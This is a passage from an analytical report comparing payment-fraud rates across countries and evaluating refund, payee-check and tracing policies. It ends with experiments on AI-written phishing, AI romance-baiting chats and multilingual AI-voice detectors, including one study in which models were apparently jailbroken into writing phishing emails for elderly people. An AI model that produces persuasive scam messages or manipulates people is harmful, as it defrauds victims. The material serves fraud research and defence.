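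| Pix | R$1,975 | R$414 | 0.0056% | 0.027% |
| UK Faster Payments | £1,101 | £822 | 0.0093% | 0.012% |
| European bank transfers | €2,155 | €5,370 | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| European card payments | €76 | €36 | 0.015% | 0.033% |

Fraud makes up a larger share of the number of payments on Britain's Faster Payments than on Brazil's Pix. But Pix's fraud rate by value is more than twice the British rate, because Brazilians use Pix for many small purchases and a fraudulent payment is nearly five times the size of an average one. The rate by number is closer to the chance that a given payment is a scam, while the rate by value is the share of the money that goes to criminals.

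The comparison between Pix and Faster Payments also depends on what counts as fraud. The Pix figures come from Zeimarani and colleagues and include only the fraud reports that banks accepted. Brazilians contested 0.030% of Pix payments, more than five times the share that banks accepted as fraud. If all of these were fraud, the Pix rate by number would be three times the British one. Some were surely ordinary disputes with sellers, but banks may have rejected some reports of genuine scams. The accepted Pix reports also include payments that criminals made from hijacked accounts, which the British figures leave out.

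French figures are even less comparable. The French rate for instant transfers, 0.041%, is more than three times the British rate by value, but OSMP doesn't count investment scams, romance scams or fake online sales as payment fraud. In UK Finance's data for 2025, investment, romance and purchase scams were 66% of the money lost to authorised payment fraud. Excluding them would cut the British rate by two-thirds and widen the gap with France. But the French figures include unauthorised transfers, and adding those to the British figures would push the British rate back up.

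Even within Britain, measured losses can depend on the definition used. PSR (2026) publishes data on claims under the refund rules that began in October 2024. Victims received £249.6 million in the year to March 2026. At a refund rate of about 88%, that implies roughly £284 million in eligible losses. UK Finance reports losses of £500.8 million from personal accounts in 2025. The PSR data exclude international payments, transfers between accounts at the same firm and claims that firms judged to be outside the rules. Of 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, 301,500 were eligible.

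### India and Africa

India's UPI is much larger than Pix or Faster Payments. It carried payments worth about 300 trillion rupees in 2025, according to DT Next's *UPI payments surge 33 pc to 228.5 billion transactions in 2025*. *From Cash to Cashless* (2024), a study of how Indians use UPI, cites a count of more than 95,000 fraud cases in the financial year 2022–23, up from 84,000 the year before.

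The two figures are years apart, so they can't give a real rate, but they do allow a rough upper limit. Even if UPI had carried only a tenth of its 2025 volume in 2022–23, 95,000 cases would be about 0.0004% of payments, less than a tenth of the Pix rate. Small purchases explain part of the gap, since 63% of UPI payments in 2025 went to merchants, and these averaged 592 rupees, or about $7. But it is more likely that the count missed most scams than that UPI is more than ten times as safe as Pix. The study also doesn't report how much money was lost.

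Africa is the largest gap in this comparison. Surveys find some of the highest shares of victims in Kenya and South Africa, but a fraud rate for mobile money can't be calculated reliably without confirmed fraud and total payments for the same system and year. TransUnion's 2.3% for Kenya doesn't measure consumers' losses, so it can't fill the gap. Kenya's mobile-money system, M-Pesa, would also need its own definitions, because its users can withdraw cash from a local agent and a scammer may not need a chain of mule accounts to get the money out.

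### Do instant payments cause more fraud?

No known study estimates the causal effect of instant payments on fraud, though one may exist in the economics literature. Most official records begin too late for a simple before-and-after comparison. Britain launched Faster Payments in 2008, but UK Finance has comparable data on authorised payment fraud only from 2020. Brazil launched Pix in November 2020, but the central bank's series on contested payments starts in January 2022.

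Without such a study, the records can still show how much of the growth in fraud came from growth in payments and how much from a change in the fraud rate. The value of French instant transfers rose 118% in 2025, to about €506 billion, and fraud on them rose by €98 million. If the fraud rate had stayed the same, fraud would have risen by about €127 million, but the rate fell, which reduced the increase by about €29 million. All the growth in fraud on instant transfers therefore came from people using them more.

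Yet the fraud rate for French transfers as a whole rose by more than a third, from 0.0011% to 0.0015%. Almost all of that rise came from the growing share of instant transfers, which have a much higher fraud rate than other transfers. If instant transfers had kept their 2024 share of the total value, the overall rate would have been about 0.0012%. This pattern would appear if instant transfers caused fraud, but also if consumers had simply moved their riskier payments to instant transfers.

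If existing fraud had simply moved with consumers to instant transfers, fraud on other transfers should have fallen. Instead, it rose by about €32 million. But scams by callers pretending to be from the victim's bank were also growing, which could have hidden a shift to instant transfers.

British figures also suggest that fraud has grown with the volume of payments. The number of fraudulent authorised payments rose by 24% between 2023 and 2025, to 519,433. The number of Faster Payments grew by almost exactly as much, to 5.57 billion in the 12 months to January 2026, so the fraud rate by number stayed at 0.0093%. The value of this fraud rose by 25%, while the value of Faster Payments probably rose by more. *Quarterly Statistical Report 2025 Q4* (2026) gives a value of almost £1.3 trillion for Faster Payments in the fourth quarter of 2025. If the other three quarters were a little lower, the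 fraud rate by value was slightly below its 2023 level of 0.012%.

#### New fraud or moved fraud

Some fraud on instant transfers may have moved from other payment methods. In France in 2025, fraud fell by €46 million on cards and €43 million on cheques, while fraud on all transfers rose by €130 million. At most €89 million of the increase could therefore have moved from cards and cheques. The true amount is probably lower, since OSMP credits the falls to new limits on remote card payments and to banks delaying suspicious cheques, and some of the criminals affected may have earned less rather than switched to transfers.

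Britain had a similar change. From 2020 to 2025, authorised payment fraud rose by about £156 million, while unauthorised fraud through online, mobile and telephone banking fell by about £93 million. Better account security may have led criminals to persuade customers to pay instead of breaking into their accounts. Even if the full £93 million had shifted this way, about £63 million of the increase would remain, and inflation would account for a good part of that.

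These records don't show whether fraud has moved from cash. *Financial Technologies, Labor Markets, and Wage Inequality* (2026), a study of how Pix affected jobs and wages, found that businesses in cash-heavy sectors adopted Pix most. Banks have a record of money sent to a swindler through Pix, but not of money handed over in banknotes. Recorded fraud could therefore rise in a country that moves from cash to instant payments even if people lost no more than before. This would affect countries such as Brazil and India more than Sweden, where people already used little cash.

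#### What differs within one system

Banks that use the same instant-payment system have very different fraud rates, so speed alone doesn't determine the rate. The PSR's *Authorised push payment (APP) scams performance report* (2024) compares Britain's 14 largest banking groups. In 2023, customers of AIB lost £38 to scams for every £1 million they sent, while customers of Metro Bank and TSB lost £266, seven times as much. Santander's rate halved in a year, from £322 to £162, while payment speed stayed the same. Part of the gap between banks comes from differences in their customers. A few big scams can also move a bank's figure, because 2% of cases accounted for 52% of the money lost. Banks' own checks probably account for some of the rest.

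Scam rates differ even more among the banks that receive the money. In 2023, smaller British payment firms received 8% of consumers' Faster Payments but 53% of scam payments. By value, they received 17% of payments and 38% of scams, so a pound arriving at a smaller firm was about three times as likely to come from a scam as a pound arriving at a large bank. The regulator, the PSR, puts the difference at 18 times, but it averages the firms' rates without weighting them by size, so a tiny firm with a very high rate counts as much as a big one. The PSR found the highest rate by number of payments among the smaller firms at PayrNet, which received 2,705 scam payments per million, about 29 times the national rate.

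Mule accounts are evidently concentrated where they are easy to open, so two countries with equally fast payments could have very different losses if one checked new accounts more strictly. This also weakens the survey evidence. Victims in poorer countries more often paid by mobile phone, but those countries may differ in their account checks as well as in their payment systems.

#### What speed probably changes

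Payment systems could change two terms of the loss formula, and the share recovered is the easier one to reason about. In the Brazilian reporting model, a third of victims report quickly. A next-day transfer would give banks extra time to help most of them but few of the others.

The effect of instant payments on the share of responders who pay is less certain. Instant payments let a scammer keep the victim on the phone until the money has gone, and they work at night and at weekends, when the victim can't easily ask a bank clerk for advice. But a scammer can also demand gift cards, cash or cryptocurrency, so these scams are still possible without instant payments. *A Taxonomy of Pix Fraud in Brazil* (Pizzolato, Lopes and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a literature review and interviews with banking professionals, found that criminals increasingly combine persuasion with technical attacks.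 It describes the methods but can't show how many victims would have lost money without Pix.

Instant payments probably increase losses by making stolen money harder to recover. The evidence, including the French rates, doesn't support the claim that they multiply fraud twentyfold. Having an instant-payment system also can't explain much of the difference between countries, since Britain, Brazil and India all have one and record very different rates.

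Europe may soon offer a better test. Banque de France (2026) reports that the number of French instant transfers rose by 70% in the first half of 2025, after banks had to stop charging more for them than for ordinary transfers. From 9 October 2025, most banks in the euro area also had to let customers send instant transfers. Researchers could compare customers of banks that introduced them because of the deadline with customers of banks that already offered them. They would need to track fraud on every payment method, so that fraud that moved from one method to another would not count as new. But banks also had to start checking the payee's name by the same date. A bank that introduced both at once might see no change in fraud because the checks prevented as much fraud as the faster transfers added.

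## What happened when countries changed their payment and liability rules

Some of the difference in fraud between countries with equally fast payments may come from rules that determine who refunds a victim, when a bank may hold a payment, and how easily a criminal can open an account or register a phone. Several governments have changed these rules since 2024, so researchers can compare losses before and after each change. In most countries, though, too much else changed at the same time for the comparison to be informative. Britain has the most detailed evidence, because its payments regulator, the PSR, required 23 firms to supply monthly data and commissioned an outside evaluation.

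### Britain's refund rule

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund customers whom scammers tricked into paying. The firm that sent the money refunds the victim up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days, and the firm that received it pays half the cost. Firms may deduct up to £100, and may refuse customers who did not take enough care, unless those customers were vulnerable. The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. Seers reported for Reuters in 2026 that the UK was still the only country to mandate refunds for authorised payment fraud.

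Many large banks already gave refunds under a voluntary code. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, code members refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023 and other firms refunded 17%. The firms that received the stolen money generally paid nothing. The table shows roughly what this meant for each pound lost. Its post-change figures assume that victims get back 88% of eligible losses, the rate the PSR reports, and that the sending and receiving firms split the cost.

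| | Code members, 2023 | Other firms, 2023 | All firms, after October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid per £1 their customers lost | 68p | 17p | 44p |
| Paid per £1 scammed into their accounts | about 0p | about 0p | 44p |

A code member now pays less when its own customers fall for a scam, but it also pays when stolen money arrives in one of its accounts. Other firms pay more in both cases.

Suppose £1 million of scam money reaches a bank's mule accounts each year, and a detection system costing £150,000 would stop 40% of it. Under the old rules, the bank would have spent £150,000 and saved nothing. If victims get full refunds and the bank pays half, the system saves the bank £200,000 in refunds. The sending bank, which pays the other half, has a similar motive to delay a suspicious payment or call the customer.

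### Whether losses fell

Frontier Economics estimates that the value of scam payments sent over Faster Payments was 21% (£73 million a year) lower in the year after the rule began than in April to December 2023, after adjusting for the summer peak in scams. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, and losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent.

UK Finance reports the opposite trend:

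| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised payment fraud | £459.7m | £484.0m | £576.4m |
| of which investment scams | £107.8m | £158.1m | £221.5m |
| of which all other scams | £351.9m | £325.9m | £354.9m |
| Share returned to victims | 62% | 56% | 61% |

UK Finance dates a scam to when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it to when the victim pays. Victims of fake investments can take many months to realise what happened, so some of the 2025 claims concern payments made before the rule took effect. To compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months. This kept 80% of the value reported for the 2023 period but left out many investment scams, the type that grew fastest in the UK Finance data.

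The difference in dating doesn't explain the whole gap. Personal accounts lost £278 million to scams other than investment scams in 2023 and £297 million in 2025. Some of this money went abroad, where the rule doesn't apply. Frontier Economics estimates that foreign payments from personal accounts rose from £21 million to £60 million. Subtracting them leaves £257 million in 2023 and £237 million in 2025, a fall of 8%. This assumes that none of the foreign payments were investment scams, and the fall would probably be smaller if some were. Slow reporting of romance scams and the different sets of firms in the two sources could each explain part of the remaining difference. Domestic scams probably did fall, but 21% looks like the upper end of what the published figures support.

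Newer figures also make slow reporting a weaker explanation. *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that UK Finance's total for authorised payment fraud rose 22% year on year to £316 million in the first half of 2026. A claim closed in 2026 involves a payment made before the rule only if the victim took more than a year to report it or the bank was slow to decide. Frontier Economics cites an average delay of up to 18 months for investment scams, but that figure comes from 594 cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents victims. People who need such a firm may have unusually slow or difficult cases.

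The evaluation could also understate the benefit because its comparison with 2023 assumes that fraud would otherwise have stayed level. Frontier Economics argues that fraud would have grown, partly because AI gives scammers better tools, but nobody has estimated by how much.

### Which firms improved

The strongest sign that the rule reduced fraud is that the firms with the most money to lose from it improved the most. Among firms receiving scam money, the five with the highest rates in 2023 cut them by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no cut. Among firms sending scam money, the five with the highest rates cut them by 43% to 88%, while changes at the five with the lowest rates ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

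Interviews support this reading. One firm outside the voluntary code said the new liability led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. The firm then added machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about 50% below forecast. A code member said that without the rule it would not have made major changes to its money-mule detection at the time. However, the firms knew they were speaking to an evaluator working for their regulator, and many also cited customer trust and existing plans as reasons for the changes.

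There are three other possible reasons why the worst firms improved most. Some probably had a bad 2023 by chance, and their rates would have fallen anyway. Payee-name checks, which compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, spread to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024. The largest banking groups had used them since 2020, so the late adopters were mostly smaller firms, where scam money was concentrated. Britain also let banks hold suspicious payments for up to 72 hours, starting at about the same time as the refund rule. The refund rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and Frontier Economics says it cannot be definitive about the size of the effect.

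### Who got their money back

Frontier Economics found that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all confirmed losses, an increase worth £39 million a year to victims. UK Finance's figures, which also count money recovered from the scammer's account, show no such rise. The share returned to personal account holders was 68% in 2023 and 64% in 2025.

The mix of scams explains some of this. Victims of purchase scams got back 65% of their losses in 2023 and 78% in 2025, while the share for victims of investment scams fell from 55% to 48%. Investment scams often involve cryptocurrency, foreign accounts or old payments, any of which can put a claim outside the rule. Refunds therefore improved for the small, quick scams that the rule covers best. Personal customers' unrefunded losses rose from £120 million to £181 million.

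Refund rates also varied by bank. After the change, they ranged from 48% to 94% of losses at firms that had belonged to the code and from 21% to 45% at the others, although Frontier Economics warns that record-keeping accounts for some of the variation. Firms outside the code deducted the £100 excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% at code members. The regulator planned a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

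### The objections, with the evidence on each

Total refund costs across the market did not change, because lower fraud offset higher refund rates, but the change for individual firms ranged from a £14 million fall to an £18 million rise. For most firms the rise was below 0.5% of revenue, and for one it was 2.6%. Firms also spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and reporting. Small providers had feared that refunds would ruin them. Frontier Economics found no clear sign that the rule had driven firms out of the market, but its data stop a year after the change.

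Banks also worried that customers would become careless once they could expect a refund. The PSR reports that firms rejected 3% of claims in the first 18 months because the customer had not taken enough care, and 2% in early 2026. These low rates are weak evidence that customers stayed careful. Firms told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove, so the rates may understate it, and one firm rejected over a quarter of its claims for carelessness. Also, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so most could not have been taking more risks because of it. Carelessness could still increase if awareness grows.

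Firms proved few claims false, rejecting 0.5% by value and 0.2% by number because the customer had invented the scam. A few firms suspect that the true share of false claims is higher and rising.

Extra checks also block or delay legitimate payments. In a pilot by Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments, new software improved fraud detection by 40% on average but flagged five genuine payments for every fraudulent one. If a similar system caught 100,000 more scam payments a year, it would also stop 500,000 genuine ones. That is only about one in 11,000 Faster Payments, but the delays would mostly affect people who buy cryptocurrency, send money abroad or resemble money mules. Frontier Economics found that use of Faster Payments kept growing.

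Frontier Economics subtracts the firms' extra costs from the £73 million fall in fraud and estimates a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. If slowly reported scams fell at the same rate, the benefit grows by £18 million. If the rule caused the whole rise in scams involving foreign accounts, the benefit shrinks by £39 million. With both adjustments, the result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The net benefit therefore depends mainly on how much fraud moved elsewhere rather than stopped.

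### Where the fraud went

The most suspicious increase was in scam payments to foreign accounts, which were roughly stable from 2020 to 2023 and then nearly tripled by 2025. The timing fits scammers moving away from domestic accounts, which banks had begun to check more closely, but general growth in international scams would produce the same pattern.

Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose more, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, according to estimates based on 13 firms. They had been growing steadily since the second quarter of 2023, before the regulator settled the final rules that December, so the refund rule cannot explain all of the rise. The Frontier Economics total already includes most of these payments, so subtracting them from the £73 million would count them twice. Because these payments grew, other domestic scams fell by more than the total did.

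Criminals seem less likely to have moved to card fraud. Losses from remote purchases made with stolen card details rose from £360.5 million in 2023 to £423.5 million in 2025, and cases rose by half, to 3.2 million. But most of the increase in losses came in 2024, when the rule applied for less than three months. Criminals obtained many of the details by tricking customers into revealing one-time passcodes, which the American definition would count as a scam. In the first half of 2026, losses to unauthorised fraud of all kinds fell 2% and cases fell 17%.

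Money that leaves the country is much harder to get back. *Enhancing Cross-Border Payments* (2026) explains why. It was written by the PIE task force, a group of banks, payment firms and industry bodies that advises a committee of central banks. No single bank sees the whole of a payment that crosses from one national system to another. Countries keep separate lists of known fraudsters and mule accounts, and privacy laws often stop banks from sharing them. Few countries let a bank pause a payment on suspicion, and there is no standard procedure for returning the money. Refund schemes cover only domestic payments, although Jones and colleagues report that some governments are discussing agreements to change that.

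The task force wants shared fraud registers, common definitions, legal protection for banks that hold payments, and rules that also cover phone companies and social media platforms. Its members would benefit from the legal protection and the wider rules. UK Finance also argues for including platforms, pointing out that 66% of British authorised fraud cases began online. Those cases accounted for only 32% of the losses because they include many small purchase scams.

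### Payee-name checks in the euro area

Since 9 October 2025, most banks in the euro area have had to check the payee's name before a transfer. The payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name and account number belong together, and warns the customer if they don't. The customer can still go ahead. The rule applied for less than three months of 2025, so that year's annual figures can't be used to measure its effect.

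In Britain, which has had the check for longer, Jones and colleagues report that it seems to have reduced certain types of fraud at the first banks to adopt it, but that evidence of an effect on total fraud is limited. The PIE task force notes that while some British firms still lacked the check, fraudsters moved to them.

A name check can only help when the victim believes that the money is going to someone else, such as a known supplier or their own bank. It doesn't help a buyer who pays the seller they meant to pay, if that seller is dishonest. British figures fit this pattern. Losses to purchase and investment scams rose from £161 million in 2020 to £340 million in 2025. Losses to all other authorised fraud fell from £260 million to £237 million, and UK Finance reports record lows for two types in this group, impersonation and false invoices. Banks' warnings and their cooperation with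 police probably contributed to the fall too.

### Singapore and Australia share the duty more widely

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing, in which criminals steal login details through fake messages or websites. Banks have set duties, such as blocking high-risk transactions for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token. A bank that fails in its duties bears the loss. If only the phone company fails in its duties, it pays. If neither fails, the victim bears the loss. The framework gives firms a reason to complete the listed steps but, unlike the British rule, no direct financial reason to do more.

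The government introduced a more forceful measure in July 2025. Police can now order banks to temporarily restrict a person's account if they believe the person is about to send money to a scammer and will not be persuaded otherwise. This is meant to reduce the share of people who pay after responding to a scam, but it overrides an adult's decision about their own money.

Singapore's police recorded scam losses of S$651.8 million in 2023 and about S$1.1 billion in 2024. Losses in the first half of 2025 were S$456.4 million, 12.6% less than in the first half of 2024. This fall came before the police had their new power. It came after the phishing rules, but those rules don't cover scams in which victims send the money themselves, which make up most scams in Singapore. Losses had also risen by about 70% in a year without any comparable change in the law, so a 12.6% fall is well within the range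 of changes that happen without new rules.

Australia's Parliament passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. The law requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, but it binds an industry only after the government designates it. Reported losses fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, before the law passed, so it cannot have caused that fall, and the small rise in 2025 does not show that it failed. Earlier measures, including the National Anti-Scam Centre, which opened in 2023, are more likely causes of the fall. Because the duties cover platforms as well as banks, Australia could eventually show whether acting where scams begin reduces losses more than making banks pay for them afterward.

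### Brazil and Malaysia chase the money

Brazil's central bank introduced its mechanism for returning stolen Pix payments in 2021. The original version could recover money only from the first account that received it, and in 2025 it recovered 9% of the amounts in accepted fraud reports. In the training case with four mule accounts, the mules emptied the accounts within minutes, so freezing them would have saved almost nothing. An upgrade that became mandatory in early 2026 lets banks follow the money into later accounts, which in that case would include the hub account and the twenty or so accounts it paid.

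Comparing the 9% baseline with the recovery rate for all of 2026 would be a fair first test of the upgrade, provided that banks don't change which reports they accept. British firms recovered 16% of eligible losses from receiving accounts after October 2024, so there is probably room to improve on 9%, but much of the money will still be lost.

Malaysia has already published early results for a similar system, the National Fraud Portal, which launched in April 2024 and automates scam reports and the tracing of stolen funds between banks. According to figures cited by the PIE task force, the portal cut tracing time by 75% and raised the amount of money frozen by 28%. The figures don't include the total stolen, so the frozen amount could have risen partly because fraud did. Even at face value, they suggest that tracing funds four times as fast brings only a modest gain. A 28% improvement would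 lift Brazil's recovery rate from 9% to about 11.5%.

### Nigeria links phone numbers to identities

In December 2020, Nigeria ordered phone companies to link every SIM card to its owner's national identity number. After several extensions, it told them to cut off the remaining unlinked lines by September 2024. Scammers who need many phone numbers would also have to buy or steal identities, and police could trace a number to a person. The fraud rate Sumsub reported for identity checks in Nigeria fell by 54% in 2025.

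The timing suggests that the rule helped, but the rate also fell by an average of 44% in Algeria, Kenya and South Africa, where the Nigerian order does not apply. Factors specific to Nigeria, including the order and police crackdowns, therefore explain at most about ten percentage points of its fall. Jones and colleagues warn that tying SIM cards to identity data can expose legitimate users to misuse of that data.

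India has no comparable result. Its central bank's innovation arm built a machine-learning tool, MuleHunter.AI, to find mule accounts. The PIE task force describes a pilot at two large state-owned banks as encouraging but gives no figures.

### What poorer countries can afford

A refund rule costs more, relative to income, where more people are victims. Refunding half of the losses in the invented Country B would cost banks $12 per adult, or 0.6% of average income. In Country A, the same rule would cost $30 per adult, but only 0.07% of average income. Banks would recover at least part of the cost by charging fees or turning away risky customers, and in Country B both would burden people with little money. Jones and colleagues point out that people who lose trust in banks may leave the formal financial system, and people who can no longer afford an account could leave too.

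Copying the British terms would also help poorer victims less. A £100 excess, about $134, would equal two-thirds of Country B's average loss of $200, compared with about 15% of the average British purchase scam of £671.

In a guide for governments that are only starting to act on scams, Jones and colleagues write that a refund scheme first needs a clear legal division of liability, firms with the money and staff to process claims, and an ombudsman or similar body for disputes. They suggest that countries with few resources start with the anti-money-laundering checks that banks already have to make and with standards for how each firm detects and responds to fraud. Both measures address mule accounts without requiring a refund scheme.

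Shared software can lower the cost of detecting fraud, because small lenders do not each have to build their own system if a central one scores payments for all banks. Tazama, an open-source monitoring program, is available to payment systems in Africa. But such software works only if staff can act on its warnings and banks know who their customers are. If richer countries tighten controls on domestic accounts and criminals respond by sending money abroad, demand for mule accounts will grow in countries with weaker checks. Banks there would then handle more stolen money even if their own rules had not changed.

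## Experiments on AI-made scams and on detection tools in different languages

Payment and refund rules take effect when the victim is about to pay or has already paid. AI could also change the earlier steps of a scam, through more convincing messages and through filters that miss scams. If either effect is stronger in some languages, it could explain part of the difference between countries. Researchers have tested both in experiments, where, unlike with complaint records, they know which messages AI produced.

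### How well AI persuades

After their interviews, Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment on the trust-building stage of romance-baiting. Their 22 volunteers came from 12 countries, mostly through an Indian university and its networks, and all were proficient in English. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two strangers, a trained human and an AI agent that added typos and delays to its replies. Nobody told the volunteers that one stranger was an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for a fake investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human 18%. The volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores (p = 0.007) and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

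The trust scores are better evidence than the app result, which is based on small numbers. About ten of the 22 people (46%) installed the AI's app and four (18%) installed the human's. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed only the human's app. If nobody did, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100, but if two people did, it would arise about 11 times in 100. The apps also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app. The human partners had six hours of training, while workers in scam compounds practise for months.

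*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of phishing email on 101 people. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient. Ordinary scam emails from online databases got 12% of recipients to click the link. Tailored emails got 54% when human experts wrote them, 54% when AI did all the work, and 56% when a human helped the AI. With about 25 people in each group, the true gap between AI and the experts could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction.

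A much larger experiment found that a human expert did better than AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its phishing training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*).

| Type of email | Delivered | Share clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
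| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |

(The published rate for the personalised AI emails is 10.0%, because the researchers divided those clicks by emails sent instead of emails delivered.)

Even with only 99 emails, the true click rate for the human-written emails is very unlikely to be below 17%. But the person who wrote them was a senior researcher who specialises in phishing, and the AI emails came from open models that the team ran on its own computers. A scammer with a stronger commercial model might close some of the gap.

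Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but that probably overstates its effect. Most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the researchers had found nothing online, and those employees clicked less often. About 600 employees with a public profile also received a generic email, and roughly 6% of them clicked. Personalisation therefore less than doubled the click rate among comparable people.

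Two other studies often cited as evidence that AI scams work don't compare AI with human scammers. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent English emails written by AI to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked at least one link. The click rate per email was about 4.5%, close to the rate for generic emails at the German university. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated personalised AI emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails from the archive of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The real emails weren't personalised in the same way, so the effect of AI can't be separated from that of personal details. Emails that felt more personal also seemed less suspicious (rank correlation −0.49).

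Cloned voices have had less testing of this kind. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played the openings of scam calls, some in AI voices and some in human ones, to people recruited through the online panel Prolific. The clips stopped before any request for money, and the listeners knew that some voices were artificial, so the study tested whether people recognise an AI voice but not whether they would pay the caller.

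### What these samples say about other countries

The people in these experiments were mostly students, university staff, American retirees and members of online panels. None of the click tests took place in Africa or Latin America, where surveys find the highest shares of victims.

Susceptibility varies between rich countries even when the people tested are similar. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) repeated an American experiment on whether people notice phishing links, with 300 German and 300 Japanese participants. Native speakers translated everything except the web addresses. The Germans matched the Americans in age, education, use of technology and awareness of phishing, yet fell for fewer of the links. The Japanese, who read a different script, fell for slightly more.

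Existing studies don't show a stable ratio between the click rates of AI emails and other emails. AI matched human experts in one experiment and got less than half as many clicks as an expert in the other. A stable ratio might be easier to apply to other countries than a click rate. If AI emails always got twice as many clicks as generic ones, for example, the same factor could apply in Kenya, whatever the click rate for generic emails there.

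Results from experiments in English could overstate the effect of AI in languages that models write badly, since awkward phrasing makes a scam easier to spot. They could also understate it, because the experiments compare AI with a fluent human writer. When nobody in a scam operation speaks the victim's language, the operation would send no message without AI. Machine translation would then expose more people to scams, which click rates don't measure.

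Costs may carry over between countries better than click rates do. Czybik and colleagues estimate that sending personalised AI emails to all 3,310 recipients costs $150, or about 45 cents per click. The human expert spent seven minutes on each email, or about half an hour per click, and would have to earn less than about $1 an hour to compete with the AI on cost. This supports the conjecture that automation makes it worthwhile to target people with little money, at least for scams that need only one message. For scams that need weeks of conversation, the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed still found trafficked workers cheaper.

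### Detecting AI voices in many languages

Software that detects AI voices gives each recording a score and flags those beyond a set threshold. A stricter threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine voices. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the software misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of genuine recordings. At that threshold, a detector with an equal error rate of 5% misses 5% of fakes and flags 5% of genuine recordings.

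*SpeechFake* (2025) trained two detectors on English and Chinese speech and tested them on 46 languages. The fake speech in the tests came from generators also used in training, so the main change was the language. One detector, AASIST, learned only from the English and Chinese recordings. The other included a speech model already trained on recordings in many languages.

| Test language | Equal error rate, AASIST alone | Equal error rate, with multilingual pretraining |
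|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60% | 0.15% |
| Chinese | 3.48% | 0.29% |
| Korean | 3.46% | 0.03% |
| Spanish | 3.74% | 0.12% |
| Italian | 5.18% | 0.16% |
| Persian | 8.62% | 0.24% |
| Japanese | 8.95% | 0.22% |
| French | 9.70% | 0.42% |
| Hindi | 20.25% | 0.98% |
| 37 other languages combined | 4.93% | 0.23% |

The error rate of AASIST, a tool for detecting AI-generated speech, was 34 times as high in Hindi as in English. The amount of speech data available in each language doesn't explain the differences between languages, because the error rate was higher for French than for Persian, and lower for the 37 smaller languages together than for Japanese. Multilingual pretraining cut the Hindi error rate to below 1%, so developers could close most of this gap.

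Pretraining on many languages doesn't always help, though. *HQ-MPSD* (2025) tested detectors on recordings in which only some of the words were fake. Detectors trained on English did much worse in seven other languages. One of these detectors was built on a model that had learned from 128 languages before its English training.

Changing the speech generator can reduce a detector's accuracy more than changing the language. When AASIST was trained only on text-to-speech fakes, its error rate was 0.44% on other text-to-speech fakes but 25.66% on fakes that a neural vocoder had rebuilt from real recordings. A neural vocoder is software that turns a compact description of a sound back into audio. A scammer who switches to a new voice generator could therefore get past a detector in English too.

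#### Low-resource languages

The widest comparison is *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026), by Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues. They generated 2,732 hours of fake speech in 66 languages, 45 of them low-resource, and ran 11 public detectors on it. They counted a language as low-resource if Common Voice, a public collection of recordings, had under 100 hours of scripted speech in it. They used existing benchmarks to set one threshold for each detector, then measured the share of fakes it caught.

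Detection rates varied widely between languages. The detector aasist3 caught 99.85% of the Danish fakes and 0.24% of the Welsh ones, although the same program had generated both. Another detector, df_arena_500, caught 40% of the fakes in English, 59% in Swahili, 7% in Hindi and almost 100% in Indonesian.

On average, 10 of the 11 detectors caught a larger share of fakes in low-resource languages than across all languages. For example, aasist3 caught 93.3% in low-resource languages and 90.4% across all languages. These are the paper's own averages, although its text says that several detectors degraded noticeably in low-resource languages.

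These high rates may reflect a tendency to flag too much speech as fake, which the test couldn't rule out because it included no genuine speech. A detector that labels all speech in an unfamiliar language as fake would catch every fake in that language but be useless. The detector aasist3 may have this problem, since it wrongly flagged about 41% of the genuine recordings in the benchmarks at the threshold the researchers used. The researchers left out genuine recordings because any taken from other collections would also have differed from the fakes in microphone and background noise, and a detector could have used those differences to tell them apart.

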